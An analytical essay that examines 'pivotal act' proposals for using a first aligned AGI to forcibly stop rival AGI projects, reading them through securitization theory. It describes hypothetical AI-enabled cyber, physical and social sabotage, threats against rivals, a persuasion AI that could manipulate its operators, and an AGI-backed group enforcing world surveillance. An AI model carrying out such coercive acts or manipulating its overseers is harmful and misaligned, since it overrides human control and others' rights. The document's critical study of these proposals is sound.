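# Pivotal-act proposals as the securitization of rival AGI development

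## What are a pivotal act and a securitizing move?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and many researchers doubt that anyone yet knows how to make it aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its builders intend without doing anything else that is harmful. Training and running the largest AI models takes graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres.

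A pivotal act is an action, usually using powerful AI, that decisively raises the chance of a good long-run outcome. Some writers on AI risk have argued that the first group to build an aligned AGI should carry out a pivotal act that stops every other AGI project against its owners' will. Their usual example is destroying the world's GPUs. In this report, "forced shutdown" means a pivotal act of this kind.

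"Securitization" is a term from international relations for the process by which people come to accept that something threatens survival and that the usual rules should therefore be set aside. The literature on pivotal acts developed separately, and the people who proposed them do not describe themselves as securitizing anything. Reading their argument through securitization theory is therefore an interpretation by outsiders, and it is useful only if it clarifies something that the proposals' own vocabulary leaves unclear.

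### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, explained the term "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference "a billion years later". A cure for cancer fails this test because it would leave the alignment problem unsolved. Making a billion dollars on the stock market also fails.

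Yudkowsky called the definition "guarded", meaning that people would be tempted to stretch it and should resist. One of his worries was research funding. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for AI safety. A researcher who would rather write a paper they know they can finish, say on self-driving vehicles putting truckers out of work, will be tempted to argue that it bears on extinction because unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each link is possible, but trucking jobs are one small factor among the very many that affect relations between countries, so nobody could expect the paper to change the odds of extinction much.

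He also used a card game to illustrate the threshold for a pivotal act. The aces in the deck are superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human), red for the good ones and black for the catastrophic ones, and a dealer turns over cards until an ace appears. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, but one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable without being pivotal. The deck might also hold a joker that permanently keeps any ace from coming up, which Yudkowsky classed as enormously significant but "not necessarily good".

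"Pivotal" originally covered disasters as well as triumphs, so an AI that killed everyone would also have brought about a pivotal event. This made questions like "How hard is the easiest pivotal act?" ambiguous, because the answer depends heavily on whether wiping out humanity counts. In November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, an editor changed the Arbital page to match what researchers by then mostly meant, and "pivotal act" came to cover only good events that drastically change the situation. The change was sensible, but it means that anyone who now calls a forced shutdown a pivotal act has already claimed that it would turn out well, which is what critics dispute.

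Meanwhile, people were starting to use the phrase more loosely. The forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* dates its author's first encounters with the term to 2020 and its wider spread to MIRI's release of a set of conversations in 2021. It suggests that most people probably picked up the term from context without reading the definition, and complains that they now apply it to anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. Johannes C. Mayer's *Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are* (2023) objects to a different misreading, in which the term means deploying AGI to take over the world. In an online argument, "pivotal act" therefore probably refers to stopping rival projects, but the writer's meaning is worth checking.

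Arbital's list of candidates is wider than that. It includes raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than anyone alive now, and using a limited AI, built for particular tasks, to scan human brains and run them as software. Yudkowsky imagines fifty researchers copied this way and run at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a century of thought takes less than four days. They would still have to solve alignment and might fail, but they would no longer be racing the rest of the world, and no one would have interfered with anyone else's hardware.

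Using a limited AI to prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences is the only entry on the list that looks much like a forced shutdown. In the nice case, the entry adds, the prevention would be temporary and the collateral damage acceptable. Even this entry is about hostile superintelligences, not rival projects. Applying it to rival projects requires a further premise, either that they would probably produce a hostile superintelligence if left alone or that nobody could tell in advance which of them would.

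The definition also rules out some forms of forced shutdown. Bombing every chip factory on Earth would be catastrophic for the world economy but probably would not qualify, since the owners could rebuild within a generation, or better algorithms might make the surviving chips sufficient to build AGI. Destroying the large GPU clusters and then preventing anyone from assembling new ones would qualify, provided the outcome was good. Taken strictly, the billion-year standard favours lasting control over a single strike. A delay can also count, but only alongside a plan for using it. One commenter under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* explained that six years are enough if a second plan needs six years to work.

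Another commenter there wanted to drop the term because it draws an artificial line through the space of possible actions and nudges people towards heroic ones. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding many layers of defence so that failures do not spread, rather than by one strong intervention. A team of heroic firefighters matters only in the rare case where those layers have failed. A defender of the concept replied that you can't tell from maxims about complex systems when a particular situation is an exception, and that AGI, which by default destroys the world, is such an exception. The reply is fair, but it will persuade only those who already accept that AGI destroys the world by default, and much of the disagreement over forced shutdown depends on that premise.

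### Securitization

Securitization theory began with a similar worry about a word being stretched. In the 1980s, some scholars wanted to extend "security" beyond armies and borders to the environment, welfare and migration. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver objected that "security" would then become a synonym for everything politically desirable. He and Barry Buzan, both of the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, proposed studying what happens when somebody calls something a security problem, instead of asking which problems really are security problems. With Jaap de Wilde, they gave the theory its standard form in *Security* (1998), which treats security as a type of politics that can apply to many kinds of issue.

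They took the central idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some utterances do things as well as describe them. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, changes the speaker's marital status. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that saying "security" is also an act of this kind. When a representative of the state applies the word to some development, the speaker moves it into a special category and claims a right to use "whatever means are necessary" to block it. The justification is that the threat must be dealt with first, because if it succeeds, the state will cease to exist as a sovereign unit and every other political question will become irrelevant.

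A comparison in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer on the theory, helps to sort out the parts. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do. Yet societies mostly live with the accidents, while since September 2001 governments have answered terrorism with mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and long wars. In the theory's terms:

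- The securitizing actors were the governments that declared the emergency.
- The threat was terrorism.
- The referent object, meaning the thing said to be in danger and to have a legitimate claim to survive, was the nation or its way of life.
- The extraordinary measures were the surveillance, the suspended rights and the wars, all of them outside the ordinary rules of law and politics.
- The audience was whoever had to go along with this for it to happen, such as voters, legislators and allied governments.

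The number of deaths did not determine which of the two problems got emergency treatment. This does not mean that the theory regards terrorism, or any other threat, as imaginary. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that successful securitization shows only that a portrayal of danger has persuaded people, and leaves open whether the danger was real. An audience can also remain unpersuaded of a real danger. Calling an argument about AI a securitizing move therefore does not imply that it is false, although people sometimes use the label as if it were a refutation.

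A securitizing move is the claim that something threatens the survival of a valued object and that extraordinary measures are needed. Securitization occurs only when the relevant audience accepts that claim. Léonard and Kaunert summarize the Copenhagen account in the same two steps. Scholars disagree about who the audience is and how to recognize acceptance. Actors in positions of authority, such as ministers and generals, have the best chance of winning acceptance, but they can still fail.

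Wæver's own example of securitization failing is Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades the communist governments there had treated unwanted change as a threat to the system's survival, and as a last resort they could rely on their allies' tanks. The regimes had lacked popular legitimacy for a very long time, so a loss of public support cannot explain the sudden collapse. Wæver's explanation is that the ruling elites themselves had stopped believing, so when the final crisis came, nobody wanted to make the call to order. This is one interpretation of a complicated event, and he admitted that the collapse had surprised him too. Still, the example suggests that calling something a security issue does not automatically work. He added that even a successful move has a downside, because the speaker raises the stakes and puts some real authority at risk.

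Two further features of Wæver's account bear on AI. First, he thought of security as a contest of wills in which one side tries to override another's sovereignty, and he doubted that environmental damage counted as a security issue, partly because hardly anyone intends it. The harm that people fear from AGI developers is also mostly accidental. Second, he wanted "less security, more politics", and recommended what he called desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of the emergency category and back to where people can bargain over it by ordinary means. His description of how threats get named does not depend on this preference.

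### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Much alarming talk about AI is not a securitizing move in the original sense. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use a scheme, adapted from Rhinard and colleagues, that distinguishes between threat-based framing, risk-based framing and ordinary politics. The table below compares the three, with an example of each from AGI governance.

| | Ordinary politics | Risk-based framing | Threat-based framing |
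|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | Something governable and open to adjustment | Conditions that could lead to harm, often with no clear enemy | A direct danger to the survival of something valued, often with a named adversary |
| What they call for | Trade-offs against other goods | Precaution, safety margins, better governance | Defence by exceptional means, including secrecy and unconstrained action |
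| An illustration | Weighing the cost of safety tests against slower products | Making every developer pass the tests before training a larger model | Destroying the developers' hardware before they can finish |

The study coded twenty-five statements about AI from US government bodies, technical and scientific organizations and the press, and found that government documents used both the threat-based and the risk-based framing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI leaned towards risk, with "risk" (about 42%) and "regulation" (about 20%) as its leading codes. A 2024 State Department statement used neither framing. The sample is small and comes from one country, and word counts are a limited guide to framing. The phrase "existential risk", which is common in writing about AGI, contains the word "risk" but refers to survival. What the speaker wants done is usually a better guide. Someone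 who cites existential risk is using the risk-based framing if they want licensing and inspections, but not if they want a forced shutdown.

Macrosecuritization is securitization whose referent object is larger than a state, such as all of humanity. A threat on that scale can also link many smaller securitizations, so that governments come to treat their separate fears as parts of one central danger.

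In 1995 Wæver held that the concept of security refers to the state, and that there was no real tradition of thinking about security in other terms. In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009), he and Buzan explained why securitization theory had concentrated on states and similar groups. Such groups can easily cast one another as threats, while a speaker who wants to protect something as large as the whole international system has trouble finding an audience. Yet the technical organizations studied by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mostly presented AI as a potential threat to humanity as a whole.

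## Why would an aligned AI be used to stop other AGI projects?

Yudkowsky made the fullest case for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In points 4 to 7, he argues that a developer who aligned an AGI would have to do more, because the existence of an aligned AGI would not prevent another company from switching on an unaligned one six months later.

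### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky argues that an AGI with the wrong goals could kill everyone, so developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try". He thinks people would work it out within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. Because he expects developers to fail without them, he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. "Aligned" is therefore a much weaker standard here than usual. A group that used such a system for a forced shutdown might, even by its own estimate, be risking a great many lives.

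According to point 4, developers can't solve the problem by deciding not to build AGI, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Over time, increasingly weak actors will be able to do it with a smaller share of the world's computing power. An agreement among the most powerful actors to hold back would only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. In 2022 he didn't expect even such an agreement, and complained that the leaders of some large laboratories, such as Facebook AI Research, disdained all talk of AGI safety.

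Point 5 responds to people who propose building only weak AI, or using AI only for some harmless purpose. Yudkowsky answers that a sponge is also very safe, but building one does not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world when it catches up with the leading developer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes in point 6 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it to perform a pivotal act strong enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned AGI.

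In point 7, Yudkowsky says there is no "pivotal weak act" of the kind many people have hoped for, which an AI could perform while being passively safe, meaning too weak to do serious harm whatever its goals. If an act were that easy, people could carry it out today without AI. They can't, because the rivals they would have to stop don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as they are. An AI that could overcome those rivals would have to do things its operators could not work out for themselves. He compares running one to running a nuclear core, which melts down unless its operators actively keep it stable. The operators also couldn't practise, because other people would notice a failed attempt to destroy the world's GPUs.

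The weakest step in this argument is from "we can't do it now" to "only a dangerous AI could do it". An AI might be useful mainly because it works fast and is cheap to copy. In a conversation in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested using AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than designing nanomachines (molecule-sized robots), because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. One reader of the exchange objected that people already do useful alignment research and can't carry out pivotal acts, so there must be some range of ability in which an AI could do superhuman alignment research but not a pivotal act. The reader admitted that the range might be so narrow that developers would pass through it almost at once. *AGI Ruin* does not show that it is narrow. Yudkowsky's evidence is that people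 have looked for weak pivotal acts and found none.

MIRI later published its own edition of the list, which replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" in points 6 and 7 and "pivotal weak act" with "pivotal weak use". The reasoning is the same, and "pivotal act" still appears in point 11.

### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". As he described it to Ngo, someone would build self-replicating nanomachines, release them into the open air and use them only to melt GPUs. *AGI Ruin* immediately adds that he does not think anyone should do this with a powerful AGI. The nanomachines would have to find GPUs in an extremely complicated environment without damaging anything else, which would make the AI needlessly difficult to align.

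He gives the example of burning all GPUs anyway because every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies considered acceptable in mainstream politics. When someone asks how he dares to propose it, he can reply, "I don't actually advocate doing that". He calls the example a "mild overestimate" of how powerful an act would have to be to prevent somebody else from destroying the world within six months or three years. He also uses it to test alignment proposals. Many that sound clever fail, he says, as soon as someone asks how they would help to align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs.

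Yudkowsky does not propose destroying the world's GPUs, but he does not reject acts on that scale either. He says that if the example did not overestimate what is needed, burning all GPUs would be the minimal pivotal task and "hence correct answer", and he could no longer deny advocating it. He objects that the plan is harder to align than it needs to be. He had told Ngo that the act he really had in mind was easier to align and also outside the Overton window, but he didn't say what it was. One reader asked whether it had ever reassured anyone to hear that the speaker wanted only something similarly extreme. Another answered that it did, because the indirection made clear that the discussion was theoretical.

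### Kinds of force

*AGI Ruin* specifies how strong the act must be but not what it would consist of. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who opposes forced shutdowns, described four kinds of forcible method. He counted a method as forcible if it violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. The table gives his examples. The right-hand column, which is not part of his account, adds an obvious way for a rival to recover.

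| Kind of force | Critch's example | How a rival might recover |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber sabotage | Hacking into competitors' computers and destroying their data | Restoring a backup, or training the model again |
| Physical sabotage | Tiny robots that find and destroy AI hardware without directly harming anyone | Buying or making new chips |
| Social sabotage | Mass media campaigns, written by AI, that shut competitors down by legal means | Moving to a country where the campaign failed |
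| Threats | Demonstrating one of these powers and bargaining with competitors to stop "or else" | Continuing in secret, or waiting until the threat loses its credibility |

The four would look very different to the public. A media campaign that ends in a court order is much closer to ordinary politics than a swarm of robots is, and one participant in an online debate thought AI-written propaganda might at least avoid angering governments. Threats might also make destruction unnecessary. Yudkowsky remarked that once an AI could safely send nanomachines to melt GPUs, it would not be much harder to demonstrate a credible ability to melt other things.

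He would choose among these by what he calls the principle of minimality, rather than by how violent they look. Under this principle, the first AGI should carry out the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, even if other plans involve fewer actions that seem conventionally risky. A persuasion campaign could do badly by this standard, since an AI that understands people well enough to change the minds of whole countries could also manipulate its operators. Breaking machines might require less understanding of people. Although most outsiders would find it bizarre, someone who accepts the principle could therefore prefer physical sabotage to propaganda on safety grounds.

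### Copies of researchers

Yudkowsky's example of fifty researchers running as software involves no force. Its appeal is that it would turn a short lead over rivals into a very long one. At 10,000 times human speed, the researchers would do 500,000 researcher-years of work in a year. If the group running them had a three-month lead, each copy would still have 2,500 years to think.

The copies could not do everything at that speed. An hour-long experiment on an ordinary computer would seem to them to take more than a year. Participants in online discussions have also doubted that the technology would arrive in time. One noted that a running human mind is a lower bound on what AI can do, so AI more capable than humans would probably exist by the time anyone could run one. Another worried that an AI good enough at neuroscience to copy a brain would have to be quite general, which would remove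 much of the safety of using a limited system.

Even if copied researchers solved alignment, a careless rival could still build an unaligned AGI. Someone would have to persuade the rival to use the solution or stop the rival, so copying researchers may only postpone the decision about whether to use force.

### Who has held this view

Critch wrote that dozens of people in and around the effective altruism and rationality communities, two overlapping movements strongly interested in AI risk, had repeatedly argued to him for a forced shutdown. Some exaggerated for effect, saying that a laboratory should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, but denied meaning it when he pressed them. At least a dozen were serious and told him that AGI laboratories should of course shut down other laboratories, by force if necessary, because otherwise nobody would. He did not think they were a majority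 of either community, and he wrote that the most successful laboratories, naming OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to support the view.

These are one critic's impressions from conversations, so the numbers are only a rough guide. His claims about the laboratories are even weaker evidence, because a company planning to sabotage its competitors would have good reason to hide it.

Critch accepted that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world allowed other projects to continue, one of them would probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denied that the leading project therefore had to stop the others itself. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way to AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders can then help regulate everyone. A commenter described the disagreement as a trade-off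 between technical and political ability. Any realistic plan needs some of both, because it falls between the extremes of someone who could build an aligned superintelligence alone in a basement, without political support, and someone who already ruled the world and needed no technology. Yudkowsky relies almost entirely on the technical side because he is pessimistic about governments.

MIRI's position has changed. Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) recalls that around 2013 the institute planned to build a "world-altering Friendly AI" (an AI that shares human values), and says it dropped the plan mainly because of new evidence about how hard alignment was. Some time after *AGI Ruin* appeared, a MIRI staff member was still recommending that groups at the frontier of AI development aim for a pivotal act, choosing whichever sufficient act was easiest to align. Someone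 objected that saying humanity needed a pivotal act was very different from recommending one to the companies building AGI, because such acts require very good judgement and the companies' researchers had shown poor judgement by doing that work at all.

The leading answer in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* is that humanity should coordinate worldwide to prevent powerful AGI for long enough to develop smarter humans, through biological augmentation or by running human minds as software. According to a footnote quoted in the same discussion, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think humanity should not even attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. MIRI now expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. On this view, nobody will have an aligned AGI that could force other projects to shut down.

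*AGI Ruin* had already said that alignment was not on course, so part of this is a change of emphasis. But MIRI's policy work directly contradicts the older plan. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI staff, compares several futures, including one in which the United States races to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. It finds the risk unacceptable in all of them except an internationally agreed halt. MIRI (2026) repeated in May that catastrophe was the most likely result if "anyone, anywhere" built superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI still wants to stop AGI projects, but it now wants the leading project to stop too.

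### Would the leader have enough of a head start?

A forced shutdown depends on the leader having a head start. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says five more actors would catch up within two years, and elsewhere he says half a dozen would-be AGI builders would destroy the world after six months. He told Ngo that, in the best case, only a very few actors would have AGI for between three months and two years. He doesn't derive any of these guesses.

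Before its lead ran out, the leader would have to recognize that it had an AGI, align it, choose an act and carry it out, while a careless competitor could skip the alignment work. If the lead was three months and alignment took four, the careful developer would no longer be ahead when it was ready to act. Its rivals might also have comparable systems by then, which could help them detect the sabotage and defend against it.

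A short lead would be enough only if AI became vastly more capable within weeks or months, so that the leader's system could overwhelm anything its rivals had. Yudkowsky considers such a jump likely, but one commenter on his conversation with Ngo did not accept the assumptions about the speed of AI progress behind the estimate of three months to two years. Another called it implausible that one lab would have a massive lead over all the others. If capabilities grow steadily and several companies stay close together, the leader may never be able to stop the rest.

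A longer lead makes the shutdown more feasible but also less necessary. Politics can change a lot in the two years after a shock, and the leading project could use that time as Critch recommends, showing governments what its system can do. The case for acting alone is strongest if the lead is long enough to do the engineering but too short to persuade governments. Yudkowsky thinks persuasion would fail anyway, because nobody in charge of a government would understand why a pivotal act was necessary.

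### What would stop people from rebuilding?

Destroying chips does not destroy the knowledge of how to make them, so a lasting shutdown would also have to keep people from making new chips. One participant in an online discussion concluded that any real pivotal act would turn the AI team into a world government backed by AGI, which seemed to them very hard to do safely.

If the nanomachines stayed in place to melt every new GPU, they would need a way to recognize one. Central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips found in every computer, can do much of the same work, and chip designers could study which features the nanomachines detect and design an AI chip without them. The nanomachines could instead destroy any computer above a certain speed, and one suggested limit is 10^15 operations per second. That would miss work split among many slower machines, as when SETI@home used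 volunteers' home computers to search for alien signals. Under stricter rules, the nanomachines would catch more of this work, but they would also destroy more of the computers that keep supply chains and the rest of the economy running.

A defender replied that whoever could do all this could also take any further steps needed. That may be right, but the pivotal act would then be permanent surveillance of the world's computers, with an AI enforcing the rules, rather than a single act. Yudkowsky's list of examples classed a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case.

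Point 4 of *AGI Ruin* says that restraint only delays the danger unless hardware and software progress both stop, and burning GPUs stops only the hardware. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2025 governance research discusses algorithmic improvements that would let someone build superintelligence with far less computing power, and the need to steer key researchers towards safer work. A lasting shutdown would therefore have to control what people do and publish as well as what hardware they own. That would be much more intrusive, and destroying hardware would not achieve it.

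Even a perfect and permanent shutdown might not give the winners much time. The forum post *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* supports this with a scenario deliberately generous to the plan. People with artificially enhanced intelligence build a limited AI that runs them as software, removes all danger from competing projects and keeps everyone calm and sane indefinitely. The group can spend as long as it likes deciding what goals to give a far more powerful AI that will shape the future, but a majority vote is enough to launch that AI, and a majority can also take away any member's vote.

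The trouble starts when the most recently enhanced members realize that the latest enhancement has changed their values. The others may vote to exclude them if they find out, so the changed members want to launch the powerful AI soon, while they still have a say in its design. As the most capable minds in the group, they may be able to persuade everyone else, and they might launch with a design that nobody has properly checked. Being good at building an AI that pursues a chosen goal does not make someone good at spotting flaws in the goal. The post cites a fairly prominent proposal for an AI that would act on humanity's idealized wishes. For years, nobody noticed that the proposal gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others.

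The problem can arise even if nobody's values change secretly. In another version of the scenario, a large population of ordinary people controls the limited AI and needs a two-thirds majority to launch the powerful one. The side with that majority is slowly losing ground to people with different values, so it has a reason to launch now.

The post acknowledges that each added detail makes its main scenario less likely. The scenario is still a good counterexample to the claim that removing competitors guarantees time to think, because it assumes so much in the plan's favour, including that the limited AI makes the group safe without interfering with anyone else's project. After a real forced shutdown, the group would have the same internal quarrels and would also have to deal with the people whose hardware it had just destroyed.

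## Does the pivotal-act argument have the form of a securitizing move?

Yudkowsky could be making a securitizing move in *AGI Ruin* even though he does not present AGI as a national security issue. The political scientist Vuori (2011) points out in *How to Do Security with Words* that people can securitize something without saying "security", just as they can make a promise without saying "promise". The test is whether the speaker's words amount to a claim of mortal danger and a call for drastic measures.

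Yudkowsky certainly makes the claim. Whether he also makes the call depends on how one reads his example of burning all GPUs.

### The parts of the argument

According to the 1998 book *Security*, the typical plot of securitizing speech includes an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. *AGI Ruin* has all three. The table compares the theory's parts with quotations from MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin*.

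| Part | Quotation | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | "We (MIRI) tried and failed to find a coherent formula" | Partly. Yudkowsky has technical standing in one community but no public office |
| Referent object | "kills everybody on Earth" | Well. The referent object is humanity |
| Threat | "an unaligned AGI that destroys the world" | Well, except that the measure falls on people |
| Deadline | "solve within a time limit" | Well |
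| Way out | "strong enough to flip the gameboard" | Well |
| Extraordinary measure | "burn all GPUs" | Disputed. Yudkowsky disclaims the example, but not acts of similar power |
| Audience | "various false things that various different people seem to believe" | Poorly. He wants to correct these people, not to get their permission |

Others before Yudkowsky have used humanity as a referent object. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* examines security speech about humanity, civilization and nature, including arguments over nuclear weapons and the climate. Yudkowsky's version is unusual because he asks to save so little, counting alignment as solved "if there are any survivors". A government that declares an emergency usually promises to protect a way of life as well as lives, so citizens can object that its measures are destroying what it promised to protect. That objection has little force against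 *AGI Ruin*, because Yudkowsky expects everyone to die and would regard almost any other outcome as an improvement.

The speaker fits the theory less well, because Yudkowsky lacks the authority of a minister or a general and doesn't run a leading AI company. The article *Security through protest* extends the theory to people without power, such as the young Nigerians who demonstrated against an abusive police squad in the #EndSARS protests. Such groups call on the powerful to deal with a threat and warn of further protest if nothing happens. *AGI Ruin* doesn't quite fit this version either, because Yudkowsky warns that everyone will die but doesn't threaten to do anything about it himself.

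A larger difference is who would get the special powers. A minister who calls something a security issue normally claims them for the minister's own state. Under Yudkowsky's argument, they would go to whoever first has an aligned AGI, and nobody knows who that would be. He can't speak for this group or promise that it would use its powers as he hopes.

### Justification or yardstick?

The original theory was mainly about speakers who want approval for something they are about to do. Vuori (2008), in *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation*, adapted it to non-democracies, where leaders have other reasons to talk about security. He breaks securitizing speech into smaller acts. The speaker claims that there is a threat, warns of what will happen if nobody deals with it, and performs a further act that depends on the speaker's purpose. A speaker who wants approval asks the audience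 to accept the measure.

In his 2011 book, Vuori distinguishes between five purposes:

- putting an issue on the agenda
- legitimating future acts
- deterring someone
- controlling people's behaviour
- legitimating past acts

In earlier work, Vuori analysed an example of the last, Deng Xiaoping's speech to the martial-law troops in Beijing on 9 June 1989. The troops had already crushed the protests, so Deng was justifying an act that nobody could now prevent.

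The claim and the warning are easy to find in *AGI Ruin*, but the request is not. Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to approve of burning GPUs. He uses the example as a test for alignment methods. An engineer who asks whether a bridge could carry a tank is similarly not proposing to drive one across it. On this reading, the example only indicates how difficult a task the methods should be able to handle.

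Most of what Yudkowsky asks of his readers is technical. Near the end of MIRI's edition, he complains that almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed, and he says that giving the field a billion dollars would produce mostly noise. In a world that was going to survive, he argues, key people would be looking for flaws in their own plans instead of leaving this to others. These passages best fit the purpose of putting an issue on the agenda. He wants researchers to work on the hard version of the problem, and he uses the GPU example to show them how hard it is.

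But Yudkowsky's disclaimer covers only the GPU example. In point 6 he also says that the few actors with AGI "must execute" a pivotal use, which is an instruction to a future group and much more than a measurement. Since he expects every known option to remain outside mainstream politics, he is telling that group to do something most people would reject.

Yudkowsky could reply that he never meant to justify anything, but Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, argues that speakers' words commit them, whatever they privately intend. Someone who says "I promise" with fingers crossed has still promised. This counts against a secret reservation, but Yudkowsky states his openly, right beside the example, so it is as much a part of what he said as the example is. It would be unfair to quote "burn all GPUs" as his policy, but fair to say that he offers a justification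 in advance for some act on roughly that scale.

*AGI Ruin* therefore serves two of Vuori's purposes. It is mainly an attempt to change what researchers work on, but point 6 also legitimates a future act. Readers can accept either without the other. Someone might use the GPU test to reject a weak alignment method and still think that carrying out a forced shutdown would be a terrible crime. The dozen or more people who seriously told Critch that laboratories should shut each other down had accepted that such an act would be legitimate, though not necessarily because of this text.

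Deterrence and control are poor fits for the pivotal-act argument. A speaker who wanted to deter Facebook AI Research would have to tell it to stop or face the consequences, but Yudkowsky doesn't address the lab.

### From the machine to its builders

MIRI's edition has a newer preface, which explains that an AI could kill people without hating them. A system whose goal was to make paperclips might kill everyone because their atoms are useful for making paperclips. At this stage, the threat is a technology. By point 7, it is partly a group of people, and the argument gets there in roughly four steps:

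1. An unaligned AGI would kill everyone.
2. Once people know how to build AGI, somebody will build an unaligned one unless something prevents it.
3. The people who would build it do not want to stop, and they are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them.
4. The first group with an aligned AGI must therefore use it to stop them.

In step 2, the developers are people who might cause a terrible accident, but in step 3 they are opponents. Yudkowsky's wording shows how quickly the problem to be solved changes from how to build a safe machine to other people. He says readers can't solve the problem today because they face "other actors who don't want to be solved".

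He also names these people. In points 5, 7 and 26, Facebook AI Research, rather than an AI, destroys the world. This is shorthand, since the researchers would die along with everybody else and Yudkowsky doesn't suggest that they want this. In point 26, a more careful company, DeepMind, discovers that its system is planning to kill people and refuses to run it, and Facebook AI Research destroys the world two years later.

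Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need to name Facebook AI Research. He says that if someone stopped that lab, an "eager open-source collaborative" might destroy the world a year later. Any developer would do as the example, and he seems to have picked this one because its leaders were openly scornful of AGI safety. Naming it does make the danger easier to picture, because a company with offices and a famous owner is a more familiar kind of threat than an unknown team that might build something in several years. That matters because, as Buzan and Wæver noted, appeals on behalf of something very large struggle to find an audience.

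The argument for a forced shutdown may not need to treat any group of people as a threat, but it does need to predict that at least one developer will go ahead before alignment is solved. If every developer could be trusted to wait, a forced shutdown would have no purpose. The prediction doesn't require any developer to be hostile, or even unusually careless, because a conscientious team could also fail if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks. Health authorities sometimes quarantine travellers who have been exposed to a disease without calling them enemies. The argument could likewise describe developers as people through whom a danger might reach everyone else.

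A quarantine is still compulsory, though, so Wæver's idea of security as a contest of wills applies. Developers want to keep working, and a forced shutdown would override them. The plan would therefore create a contest of wills to prevent an accident that no developer intends.

The measure is also broader than the danger. DeepMind behaves well in point 26, yet burning all GPUs would destroy its hardware along with Facebook's, and the GPUs of people who only play video games. Stopping careful developers along with careless ones requires the premise that nobody can tell them apart in advance. That premise may well be true, but it concerns what the group with AGI can find out, and it doesn't make the developers who lose their hardware any more dangerous.

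### Does a forced shutdown need an audience?

One objection to reading *AGI Ruin* as a securitizing move is that its first readers were a small research community on a forum, with no power to declare an emergency. But MIRI has since aimed at a wider readership. The newer preface cites a statement on extinction risk endorsed by hundreds of scientists, and a CNN headline about a report for the State Department that said the United States "must intervene".

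The audience for a securitizing move does not have to be large. Critical Legal Thinking notes that it can consist of political, economic or military elites. For a forced shutdown, the agreement that matters most is that of the people who would carry it out, such as the AI company's executives and the engineers who run its most powerful system, because the shutdown might not happen if they refused. Some of them probably read the same forums as alignment researchers, so a small technical readership could be a more useful audience for this argument than the general public.

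A more serious objection is that a forced shutdown is supposed to work without anyone else's acceptance. Yudkowsky expects the known pivotal acts to stay outside the Overton window, which in the theory's terms means that the wider audience will reject them. A minister who expected this would have to persuade people or give up, but a group with a powerful enough AGI could go ahead anyway.

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, describes a more typical case of securitization. American officials have presented Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat, and Max argues that their success depends on whether European companies, policymakers and publics accept that claim. Europeans would have to stop buying the hardware, whereas a pivotal act that used nanomachines to melt GPUs would not need the owners to agree that GPUs are dangerous.

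This makes the plan look less like securitization than like the German jurist Carl Schmitt's older idea that the sovereign is whoever decides when the normal rules no longer apply. Critics have often found securitization theory similar to Schmitt's. Vuori answers that a securitizing speaker can't decide the outcome, because the audience may reject the move, just as a general can choose to attack the enemy's flank but can't choose to succeed. But the group in Yudkowsky's argument could decide that the rules no longer applied, and nobody else's disagreement would change what happened.

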